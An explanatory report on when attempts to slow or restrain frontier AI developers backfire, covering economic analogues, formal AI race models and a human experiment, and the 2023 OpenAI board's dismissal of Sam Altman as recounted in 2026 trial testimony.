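# When attempts to slow or restrain AI developers backfire

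## What it means for restraint to backfire

An attempt to slow the development of advanced AI backfires if it leaves that development faster or more dangerous than if nobody had tried. Governments, company boards and AI developers themselves have made many such attempts since 2022, and critics have claimed that several of them backfired.

This report covers attempts to slow or restrain a handful of *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. A *governance intervention* is a deliberate act by a body with authority over such a company to change what the company does. A *restraint* is a governance intervention meant to slow, stop or limit the training, release or use of AI systems.

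Different bodies can restrain developers in different ways. A board can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in 2023. A regulator can ban access to a product, as Italy's did with ChatGPT, or require permission before its release. China has something close to a licence. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), developers there have had to go through security assessments and content reviews before deploying a generative model since July 2023. A legislature can write duties into law. The European Union's AI Act, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), requires "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment and policing to pass an assessment before they enter the market, and sets further duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A national government can control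 an input, as the United States does by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. And a company can bind itself with a pledge, often an *if-then commitment*, which is a promise to adopt a safeguard or stop work if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability.

Each lever has a *theory of change*, the steps by which the people using it expect to get the result they want. A regulator that blocks a chatbot expects the company to want its users back, fix the fault, and return with a safer product, but any of those steps can fail.

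### Backfire, failure and side cost

A restraint *backfires* when the measure it was meant to improve ends up worse than it would have been without the restraint. It *fails* when that measure ends up about where it would have been anyway. It causes *side harm* when it makes some other measure worse, such as sales or access to a useful product. People often confuse the three.

Suppose a government orders Company A, the leading developer, to stop training new models for six months. It wants to delay the day when any company has a model that can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. Without the order, that day would have come in month 24. Company B takes the lead, and Company A loses $2 billion in sales, which is a side cost whether or not the order works. If the day now comes in month 27, the order has worked, with a delay of three months. If it comes in month 24, because B was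 just as close, the order has failed. If it comes in month 22, because A's engineers and investors went over to B and B moved faster with them, the order has backfired by two months.

An outsider sees the lost sales and the new leader in all three versions, so neither fact helps to tell the versions apart. To do that, the outsider would need to know that the day would have come in month 24 without the order, which nobody can observe. An outsider who thought it would have come in month 30 would call even the successful order a backfire, and one who thought month 20 would call the backfire a success.

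That missing number is the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the intervention. Any claim that an intervention succeeded or backfired depends on an estimate of it. The estimate can draw on the pace of progress before the intervention, on similar developers whom the intervention did not affect, or on plans that a company wrote down beforehand. If a company drops a project after a new rule, the rule may have had nothing to do with it. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed the literature on why organisations abandon AI systems and found six groups of reasons: law, ethical concerns, pressure from stakeholders, technical trouble during development, changes inside the organisation, and lack of money, skill or computing power. Their cases cover all kinds of AI systems, not frontier models in particular, but the difficulty is the same.

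Whether a restraint has backfired also depends on what one measures. Three measures matter most in disputes about frontier AI: how fast capability grows, how safe the leading developer is, and how much power overseers keep to act later. One intervention can affect these differently. Suppose a regulator blocks a model for a month and gets real repairs to it, but then loses a court case that strips the regulator of its authority. The developer is safer and research continues at the same pace, but the regulator has less power over the next dangerous model. That loss is a backfire if the regulator wanted to establish lasting oversight, but a side effect if it wanted a safer product. The aim of the people who intervened therefore matters, and critics who replace the stated aim with their own can find a backfire almost anywhere.

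### Where the idea comes from

The classic treatment of the general problem is the sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton listed several reasons why actions have results that nobody foresaw. People may lack knowledge or make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore other consequences, or their values may require the action whatever follows. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. Merton also warned that it is hard to establish which later events an action caused, and he did not equate unanticipated consequences with bad ones.

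Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, measured one such result in 1975. He studied the first American car-safety rules, from 1966, which made seat belts and other devices compulsory. Engineering studies implied that without the devices about 20% more people would die on the roads each year. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. The assistant could find no benefit. Drivers who felt safer drove more recklessly and had more accidents, and although these tended to be less harmful, the death toll did not fall. The rules therefore failed rather than backfired, with more non-fatal accidents as a side effect.

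Other economists soon disputed how large this *offsetting behaviour* was. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but concluded that the devices' direct engineering benefit was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on a richer data set and found little or none. Most of the tests that Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) surveyed did detect offsetting, but they used aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers responded. Peltzman now calls his study "primitive" and says that his critics accept the theory but dispute the magnitude. The same caution applies to AI, because we can easily think of ways a rule might provoke a counter-reaction without knowing whether the reaction outweighs the rule.

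*Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008) sets out two further ideas from climate economics. One is *carbon leakage*. Suppose some countries cut their use of oil while the owners of oil keep pumping as planned. The world price falls, other countries buy more, and total emissions do not change. Because supply is fixed, the leakage is complete and the policy fails.

Sinn's other idea, the *green paradox*, is a true backfire. An owner of oil can sell a barrel today and bank the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell later. Waiting pays only if the profit per barrel grows at least as fast as money in the bank. In symbols, the owner is indifferent when

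*i* = *Ṗ* / (*P* − *g*),

where *i* is the interest rate, *P* the price, *Ṗ* its rate of increase and *g* the cost of extraction. A carbon tax that starts low and climbs takes more from late sales than from early ones, so owners pump sooner and warming speeds up. The details of the tax decide the result. A tax at a constant rate does no such harm, and where extraction is costly it even slows pumping a little. In Sinn's model the dividing line is a tax rate that grows each year by the owner's discount rate multiplied by the share of extraction cost in the price. Sinn puts production costs at about 15% of the oil price in 2006; with a discount rate of 5%, chosen here for illustration, the line lies at 0.75% a year. A tax that rose from 20% to 21% within a year would be well over it.

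For years this was mostly theory. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, tested it on the Waxman-Markey bill, an American climate bill that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but never passed. They compared daily prices of oil futures with the odds of passage on a prediction market. Futures prices fell when the odds rose, as they should if traders expected owners to pump sooner. They estimate from these prices that passage would have raised the world's current oil consumption by 2%. The bill also called for an 83% reduction by 2050, so whether it would have backfired depends a good deal on which years one counts.

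The evidence on AI is likely to be weak compared with Norman and Schlenker's. Earlier work had looked at a single event, the day in April 2010 when a key senator abandoned the bill. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill unfolded in the same week, so the two effects on fuel prices are hard to separate. Norman and Schlenker avoided this problem by using a year and a half of daily changes in the odds. Restraints on AI companies are nearly all single events, and they tend to come in weeks with a lot of other news.

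Fishing offers a more direct observation. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2018) used satellite data to follow boats around the Phoenix Islands, site of one of the world's largest marine reserves. Fishers more than doubled their effort once they learned that the area was due for protection, and the extra fishing equalled the amount the ban would later prevent in a year and a half. The reserve would have looked like a backfire on its opening day, but a year and a half of enforcement would have made up the difference. In a later comment, *Can you actually make a problem worse by promising to solve it?*, McDermott and Meng rejected any suggestion that the reserve was not worth having.

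The analogy with AI holds only in part. Oil and fish are stocks, so people can't take later what they have already taken. A company that rushes to train a model uses nothing up, and it can build on the capability it gains. An early rush in AI might therefore never be offset later, as the early fishing was.

### Seven routes to a bad result

*Evasion* happens when a restrained company or its users continue the activity a rule was meant to cover, but by a route outside the rule. The EU's threshold counts the computation used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that this leaves out inference, the computation used to run a finished model, although more inference can make the same model more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and may stay below the threshold.

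*Displacement*, modeled on leakage, occurs when the work moves to another developer, another country or another kind of system, so a cut at one company may not reduce the total. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to places with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* replies that China, the destination usually assumed, has binding rules of its own that may slow its firms more than Western ones. A rival may also take greater risks once the leader slows down, a possibility researchers study with formal models of AI races.

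Most rules are announced before they take effect, and rulemakers tend to assume that little will change in the meantime. *Anticipatory acceleration* means speeding up an activity because you expect a restriction on it, as the oil owners and the fishers did. A developer might bring forward a training run, or a buyer might stockpile chips before an export ban.

A pause on training is meant to gain time, but it can also create an *overhang*. This is unused capacity, mainly computing power, that builds up because chip factories and researchers can keep working during the pause. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once, and a sudden jump in capabilities may be harder to handle than the steady growth it replaced. Critics raised this objection to the 2023 call for a six-month pause.

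*Counter-mobilisation* occurs when a first restraint leads the companies and their allies to organise, spend money and find political support, which makes later restraint harder. People who impose a first restraint often hope that it will make the next one easier. The usual example of counter-mobilisation is the dispute over California's bill SB 1047.

An overseer may also lose a means of restraint by using it, in which case the theory's assumption that the overseer can act again fails. This is *loss of the overseer's own power*. Directors who dismiss a chief executive can lose their seats, and a country that withholds a product can drive the buyer to make its own. Some power is lost even without restraint. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, so control over chips weakens with time. Only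 the loss that the restraint itself causes can count as a backfire.

*False assurance* occurs when a company meets the formal requirements and the public and the regulator relax, but the danger remains or grows. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues, without presenting data, that risk-based AI rules in general have this effect. He says firms learn to design around the legal categories and shift risk to users or to less visible activities, while audits and certificates create "a false sense of control".

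*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) tests this idea by simulating eighty firms that learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit to operate, first under a vague rule and then under a precise, machine-readable one. Under the precise rule, the share of firms just inside the limit rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202 on the model's scale. The paper assumes the costs and harms, including that behaviour at the edge is both cheaper and more harmful, so the result shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how often real firms behave this way. Perhaps more usefully, harm fell to 0.177, almost the level under the vague rule, when the simulated regulator varied its audits at random and also stepped in on signs of actual harm, with the same expected number of audits.

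## Why slowing one developer can raise the risk in a race

Most arguments that restraining developers makes AI more dangerous assume that the developers are racing each other. If a regulator slows the company in front, its rivals get closer, and a company with a rival close behind has less time to spend on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this intuition into a small mathematical model that researchers who study AI races still cite.

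### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one counts. The model has these parts:

- *Capability* (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- *Safety* (*s*) is how much care a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each team chooses its own level.
- A team's *score* is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Every bit of safety therefore costs the same amount of speed.
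- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- *Enmity* (*e*) is how much a team minds a rival's victory. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can let the leader win, in which case the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Or it can undercut the leader. It has to make up the gap in capability by skimping, so its own safety must be just under *s* − Δ, and that is also roughly what it can expect to get. Undercutting pays if

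*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can thus afford a safety level of Δ/*e* and no more. If it were any safer, the follower would overtake it, and if it were any less safe, it would be running a risk for nothing. When the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with only a brief explanation. (For enmity below 1 their rules also permit less safe outcomes, in which the follower threatens to win at a safety level so low that it would regret winning. They leave these out, reasonably enough.)

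Now suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4. A regulator can slow one team or both, which here means reducing their capability.

| What the regulator does | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Slows only the leader, by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Slows both teams, by 0.2 each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Slows only the follower, by 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% |

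Slowing only the leader is a backfire in the strict sense if the regulator wanted to make a disaster less likely. The risk rises because the leader has less room to slow down for safety without losing its lead, even though no developer in the example has become more reckless by temperament. Slowing only the follower, as American controls on chip exports try to do to Chinese developers, lowers the risk.

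In this model, a restraint on the leader is most dangerous when it is just strong enough to produce a tie, because the risk depends only on the gap between first and second place. If the regulator slows the leader by 0.4, the teams are level and disaster is certain. If it slows the leader by 1.0, the former follower leads by 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%, which is better than doing nothing.

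We can't use this formula to calculate the risk from OpenAI's lead, because the model measures leads in units of safety, not months, and nobody has measured enmity for a real company. The model also leaves out time, so delay has no value in it and slowing both teams changes nothing. People who call for a general slowdown usually want the time for safety research, and we can't use the model to judge whether that time would help.

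### More teams and more information

With more than two teams, the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. In a race where capability matters a good deal (*µ* = 2), enmity is 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* give an average chance of disaster of 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to 23%. The paper therefore suggests encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

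Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the same two-team race, the chance of disaster is 42% if all capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if no team knows even its own. A team that knows a rival is close will cut safety to stay ahead, while one that knows nothing has to choose a safety level that makes sense on average. In the model, knowing nothing is never more dangerous than knowing something, but making all capabilities public is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own, when enmity is low and capability matters little. The effect of adding teams also has an exception. Extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats a large field.

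Regulators usually begin by asking developers to report their capabilities, but publishing how close the second-placed company is could make the leader hurry. However, this result applies only to knowledge of capabilities. In the model, all the teams can already work out how safe the others will be, so the result is not evidence against a rule that makes safety practices public.

### When regulating a race helps

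Armstrong and colleagues work out how safe the teams will be. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and Francisco Santos study whether a regulator should step in, using a series of models from evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race in which a safe team gives up a small amount of payoff each round and moves one step. An unsafe team gives up nothing and moves *v* steps, with *v* greater than 1, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has won.

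Suppose the prize is large and close. If both teams are unsafe, they reach it *v* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. As a group they do better by being safe when *v*(1 − *p*) < 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

What each team will actually do is another matter. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, in both cases faster and subject to the risk. Safe behaviour spreads only if ½ > *v*(1 − *p*)(1 + ½), or

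*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, in the "compliance zone", the danger is so great that teams choose safety anyway, and a rule has no effect. Between 33% and 78%, in the "dilemma zone", everyone would be better off safe but unsafe behaviour takes over, so a rule helps. Below 33%, in the "innovation zone", the teams as a group gain by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues conclude that a rule against it does harm.

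That harm differs from the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. A rule that made teams safe in the innovation zone would still prevent disasters. It would also delay the prize, and in the model that delay is the greater loss, so the rule has a harmful side effect but has not backfired. "Social welfare" here is the average payoff of the teams in the race. The thresholds don't change if those teams share the damage among themselves, but the average leaves out harm to bystanders. A technology with a 30% chance of disaster would fall in the innovation zone, and I doubt bystanders would put it there.

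With more teams, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a larger field is more likely to contain at least one team that cuts corners. If the prize is far away and teams' payoffs come mainly from what they earn each round, safe teams do well without any rule. Any conflict that remains in such a long race is reversed, and closer monitoring lowers the teams' average payoff. A regulator would therefore need to know the risk, the speed advantage and the length of the race, but early on it has no data on any of them.

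A restraint can also apply only to teams that behave unsafely. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe teams can slow a rival they have just seen behave unsafely, though doing so also slows them somewhat. If the penalty is severe enough to bring both teams to a halt, safe behaviour prevails throughout the dilemma zone. But the same penalty suppresses useful risk-taking in the innovation zone, so the paper calls it a "double-edged sword". Rewards that speed up safe teams avoid that problem in several of the paper's scenarios. In the two-team example, such a reward would widen a careful leader's lead, while an order to slow down would narrow it.

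The rules in these models stay fixed once the race begins, but in practice developers lobby and regulators change their minds. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how developers and regulators influence each other as an open research question, and suggests that small changes in regulation may have large effects that depend on what came before.

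### A race with paid players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the race on people. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also immediately earned more points, 2.4 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race ran for at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

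Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then lose all earnings from the race in a "setback". The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices the winner had made, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe about as often under the 90% cap (56.4% of the time) as under the 60% cap (55.8%), a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer under the 90% cap. Players' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results had departed from their original model. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The differences from the other two groups were small to moderate (*d* = 0.34 and 0.32), with *p*-values just under 0.05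 after correction.

The finding in the title, "Falling behind drives unsafe development", comes from further analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, and they warn that their central findings are exploratory. The best-supported of these is that players responded to their rival. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than this, and weaker than the title suggests. Being one step further ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only after both players had chosen Safe, and the result was significant in one of the two full models (*p* = 0.048) and not in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, being further ahead was estimated to raise the odds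 instead.

The experiment also did not test the main question, which is what happens when one player is slowed down. All three groups faced the same competition, and only the winner could suffer a setback, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a disaster hurts everyone. If players do tend to copy each other, that could help restraint as well as hinder it, because a rival might follow a company that visibly became more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safety.

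### Dropping the assumptions

The claim that slowing the leader raises the risk depends on several assumptions about the race, and some of them are doubtful for AI.

**One winner.** Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI determines the outcome. RAND, an American research institute, describes two views of whether an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, would last. On one view, rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, as with earlier technologies. On the other, AGI may allow a leader to stay ahead permanently. If leads erode, companies lose less by coming second, so enmity should be lower. With enmity at 0.2, cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 does not raise the risk, because the leader is still far enough ahead to choose complete safety. But if the companies that finish later can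 also cause a disaster, the leader's safety is not enough to prevent one, and a large lead gives less protection than the formula implies.

The team with more knowledge does not always move first, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can each deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to have much chance of winning, the risk rises when the trailing state catches up, much as in the two-team example. If enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it will gamble on an unsafe version to get ahead, and the risk falls when it catches up. Under those conditions, slowing the leader until the two were level could make the race safer, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* predicts certain disaster.

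The argument assumes that safety work always slows development, which is often a fair description. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, treats the tradeoff as a choice about how to divide resources between performance and safety. But some safety work surely pays for itself, since customers want models that follow instructions, and a leader would keep doing that work however small its lead. The conclusion about slowing the leader would then apply only to safety work that does slow development.

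When firms' resources can vary, slowing every firm equally can change the risk of catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they then have enough for both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms and lower it when there are many.

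**In the model, the follower does not learn from the leader.** The two teams' capabilities are independent, so slowing the leader does not slow the follower. In practice, a follower can learn from the leader's published results, model outputs and proven methods, so slowing the leader may slow the follower too. If the follower loses half as much capability as the leader does, slowing the leader by 0.2 reduces the lead only to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70% instead of 80%. If the follower loses just as much, the risk does not change.

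Suppose a regulator sets a minimum safety level instead of slowing anyone. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but the results follow from the rules of their model. In the example with enmity 1 and a lead of 0.4, a minimum of 0.5 that binds only the leader lets the follower win with a safety level just under 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 90%. A minimum of 1 for the leader alone would lower the risk to about 40%, although the leader would still lose. A rule for one company is therefore most dangerous when it is strict enough to make that company lose but not strict enough to make the new winner careful. If the 0.5 minimum binds both teams, the follower can't go below it, so the leader can win with a safety level of 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10%.

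A company's own binding promise would work the same way as a rule that binds only that company. Yet UChicago Harris reports that in the economists' model, if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, making the race safer. The two models differ in how a team wins. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the smallest advantage decides the race, so when the leader binds itself, the follower becomes a little safer but also becomes the winner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that speed improves a firm's chance of being first but doesn't guarantee it, so a promise lowers the firm's chance and gives its rivals less reason to hurry. Their assumption seems closer to AI research, where nobody knows exactly which project will succeed.

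Agreements also have to work when some teams cheat. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams choose whether to sign a mutual promise to be safe. Only teams that sign and then break the promise face a penalty, from the other team or from an outside institution. This produces more safe behaviour in the dilemma zone than penalties alone, and leaves teams free to take risks in the innovation zone. The regulator no longer has to know which zone the race is in, but someone still has to detect broken promises.

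Between rival states, there may be nobody to impose the penalty. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, examines bargains in which the leader shares technology and the follower stops racing. The follower can start again if the leader breaks its word, so the bargain does not rely on trust or perfect monitoring. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the leader's lead is neither too large nor too small. Slowing the leader could therefore make a bargain possible if its lead had been too large, or prevent one if its lead was already small.

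## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

An AI developer's directors, managers, staff and investors may disagree about how careful to be, though models of AI races treat each developer as a single player. At OpenAI they disagreed in public in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on the 17th and had agreed to take him back by the night of the 21st. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. Critics have cited the episode as evidence that trying to restrain a frontier developer only makes it bolder.

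### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its former chief scientist, said in court in 2026 that it had some success raising money from donors, but not enough to pay for the enormous computers he thought the work required, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a subsidiary that could take money from investors. It capped their profits, at 100 times their stake for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

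OpenAI's non-profit board controlled its "capped-profit" company. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and they could dismiss a chief executive who was not serving it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018, testified that the structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors but worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

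Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023 and had not been replaced by November, so four votes from the remaining six directors were enough to remove Altman. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the board's chairman and OpenAI's president, worked for the company, while McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Helen Toner were outside directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

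The directors did not trust Altman's word. They wanted to replace him with a chief executive they could trust, so that the board would know enough about the company to judge whether it was serving its mission. The plan required the staff to stay, Microsoft to keep supplying computing power, and the new chief executive to stand by the decision to remove Altman.

### Candour or speed

The board's announcement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no examples. Journalists explained the dismissal by pointing to a dispute that many people in the industry already knew about. *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) described employees who saw Altman's commercial push as a betrayal of the mission. In this account, the directors dismissed Altman because he was going too fast.

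Better evidence about their motives came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI, accused Altman and Brockman of improperly turning a charity into a business. Of his more than twenty claims, only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained when the trial began, according to Mint. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reported. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it and dismissed both claims, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Musk said he would appeal. The ruling does not clear Altman, because the court never decided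 whether he had misled his board or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

The testimony deserves more weight than the leaks of 2023, because the witnesses spoke under oath and lawyers for both sides questioned them. It still calls for caution, because Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest and OpenAI's wanted the directors to look careless. Sutskever valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

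With those cautions, the sworn evidence mostly supports the board's stated reason. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He told the court that Altman's conduct was not the way to reach any grand goal, including safe AGI. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, led to the dismissal, rather than any single act. She had learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders.

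People with no reason to protect the old board also rejected the idea that it dismissed Altman over the speed of development. Emmett Shear, whom the directors brought in as interim chief executive, wrote at the time that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The next board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only that summary and had an interest in reassuring customers, but the people who dismissed Altman and those who reinstated him agree that the pace of development was not the reason.

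Several of the complaints about Altman's candour concerned safety checks. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that this was not true, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the release of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the directors. Toner had also co-written a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its first chatbot. A director with those concerns could care about candour because she cared about safety. But the evidence suggests that the directors wanted to know whether OpenAI had done its safety checks, rather than that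 they wanted it to slow down.

Altman denies the charge. He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and regretted what he called misunderstandings, according to California Insider. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, told the court that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, CNA reported.

The case against Altman in 2023 also had fewer independent sources than the memo's length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not checked her accounts with the other people named in them. "It didn't occur to me", he said. Asked whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model released that November, had gone through the safety board, he said he did not know. At the time, he had thought he knew whether Altman supported that review, but his information was secondhand. Murati has since given her own account under oath, which makes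 the case stronger today than when the directors voted.

If the board dismissed Altman to restore its ability to oversee the company, the dismissal was a governance intervention and only loosely a restraint. In that case, whether it backfired depends first on how it affected the board's oversight. Any effect on the pace of AI development, good or bad, was a side effect.

### Five days in November

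At noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call with every other director except Brockman. According to Lopatto (2026), he later testified that he had warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they had told him it was too late to stop it. They also removed Brockman as chairman. He was supposed to stay on as president, but he resigned that evening. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

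By this point the directors had used the only power they had, their votes, and everything else depended on how other people reacted. Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way", which was a serious misjudgement. A group of investors led by Thrive Capital was about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. For many employees the sale would have been the largest payment of their lives, and nobody would pay that price for a company without its leaders. Employees may also have had motives other than money. The directors had given them no example of what Altman had done wrong, and McCauley testified that the board was hearing of calls in which Altman and Brockman told staff there had been "an evil coup".

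On Saturday, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who recalled the exchange in his deposition, could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think this was such a case.

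That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. A merger would have removed one competitor from the race, but no witness is on record as giving that as the reason for the talks.

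On Sunday, Murati's position mattered most. She knew the board's grounds for dismissing Altman because she had supplied much of the evidence. As interim chief executive, she could have told the staff that those grounds were good, but she did not. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust, and that she wanted Altman back. According to Toner's testimony, as The Verge (2026) recounts it, Murati would stay in the post only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and she did not seem to understand how pivotal her role was.

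That night the directors replaced Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear had no following inside OpenAI, and its senior staff wanted Altman back. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

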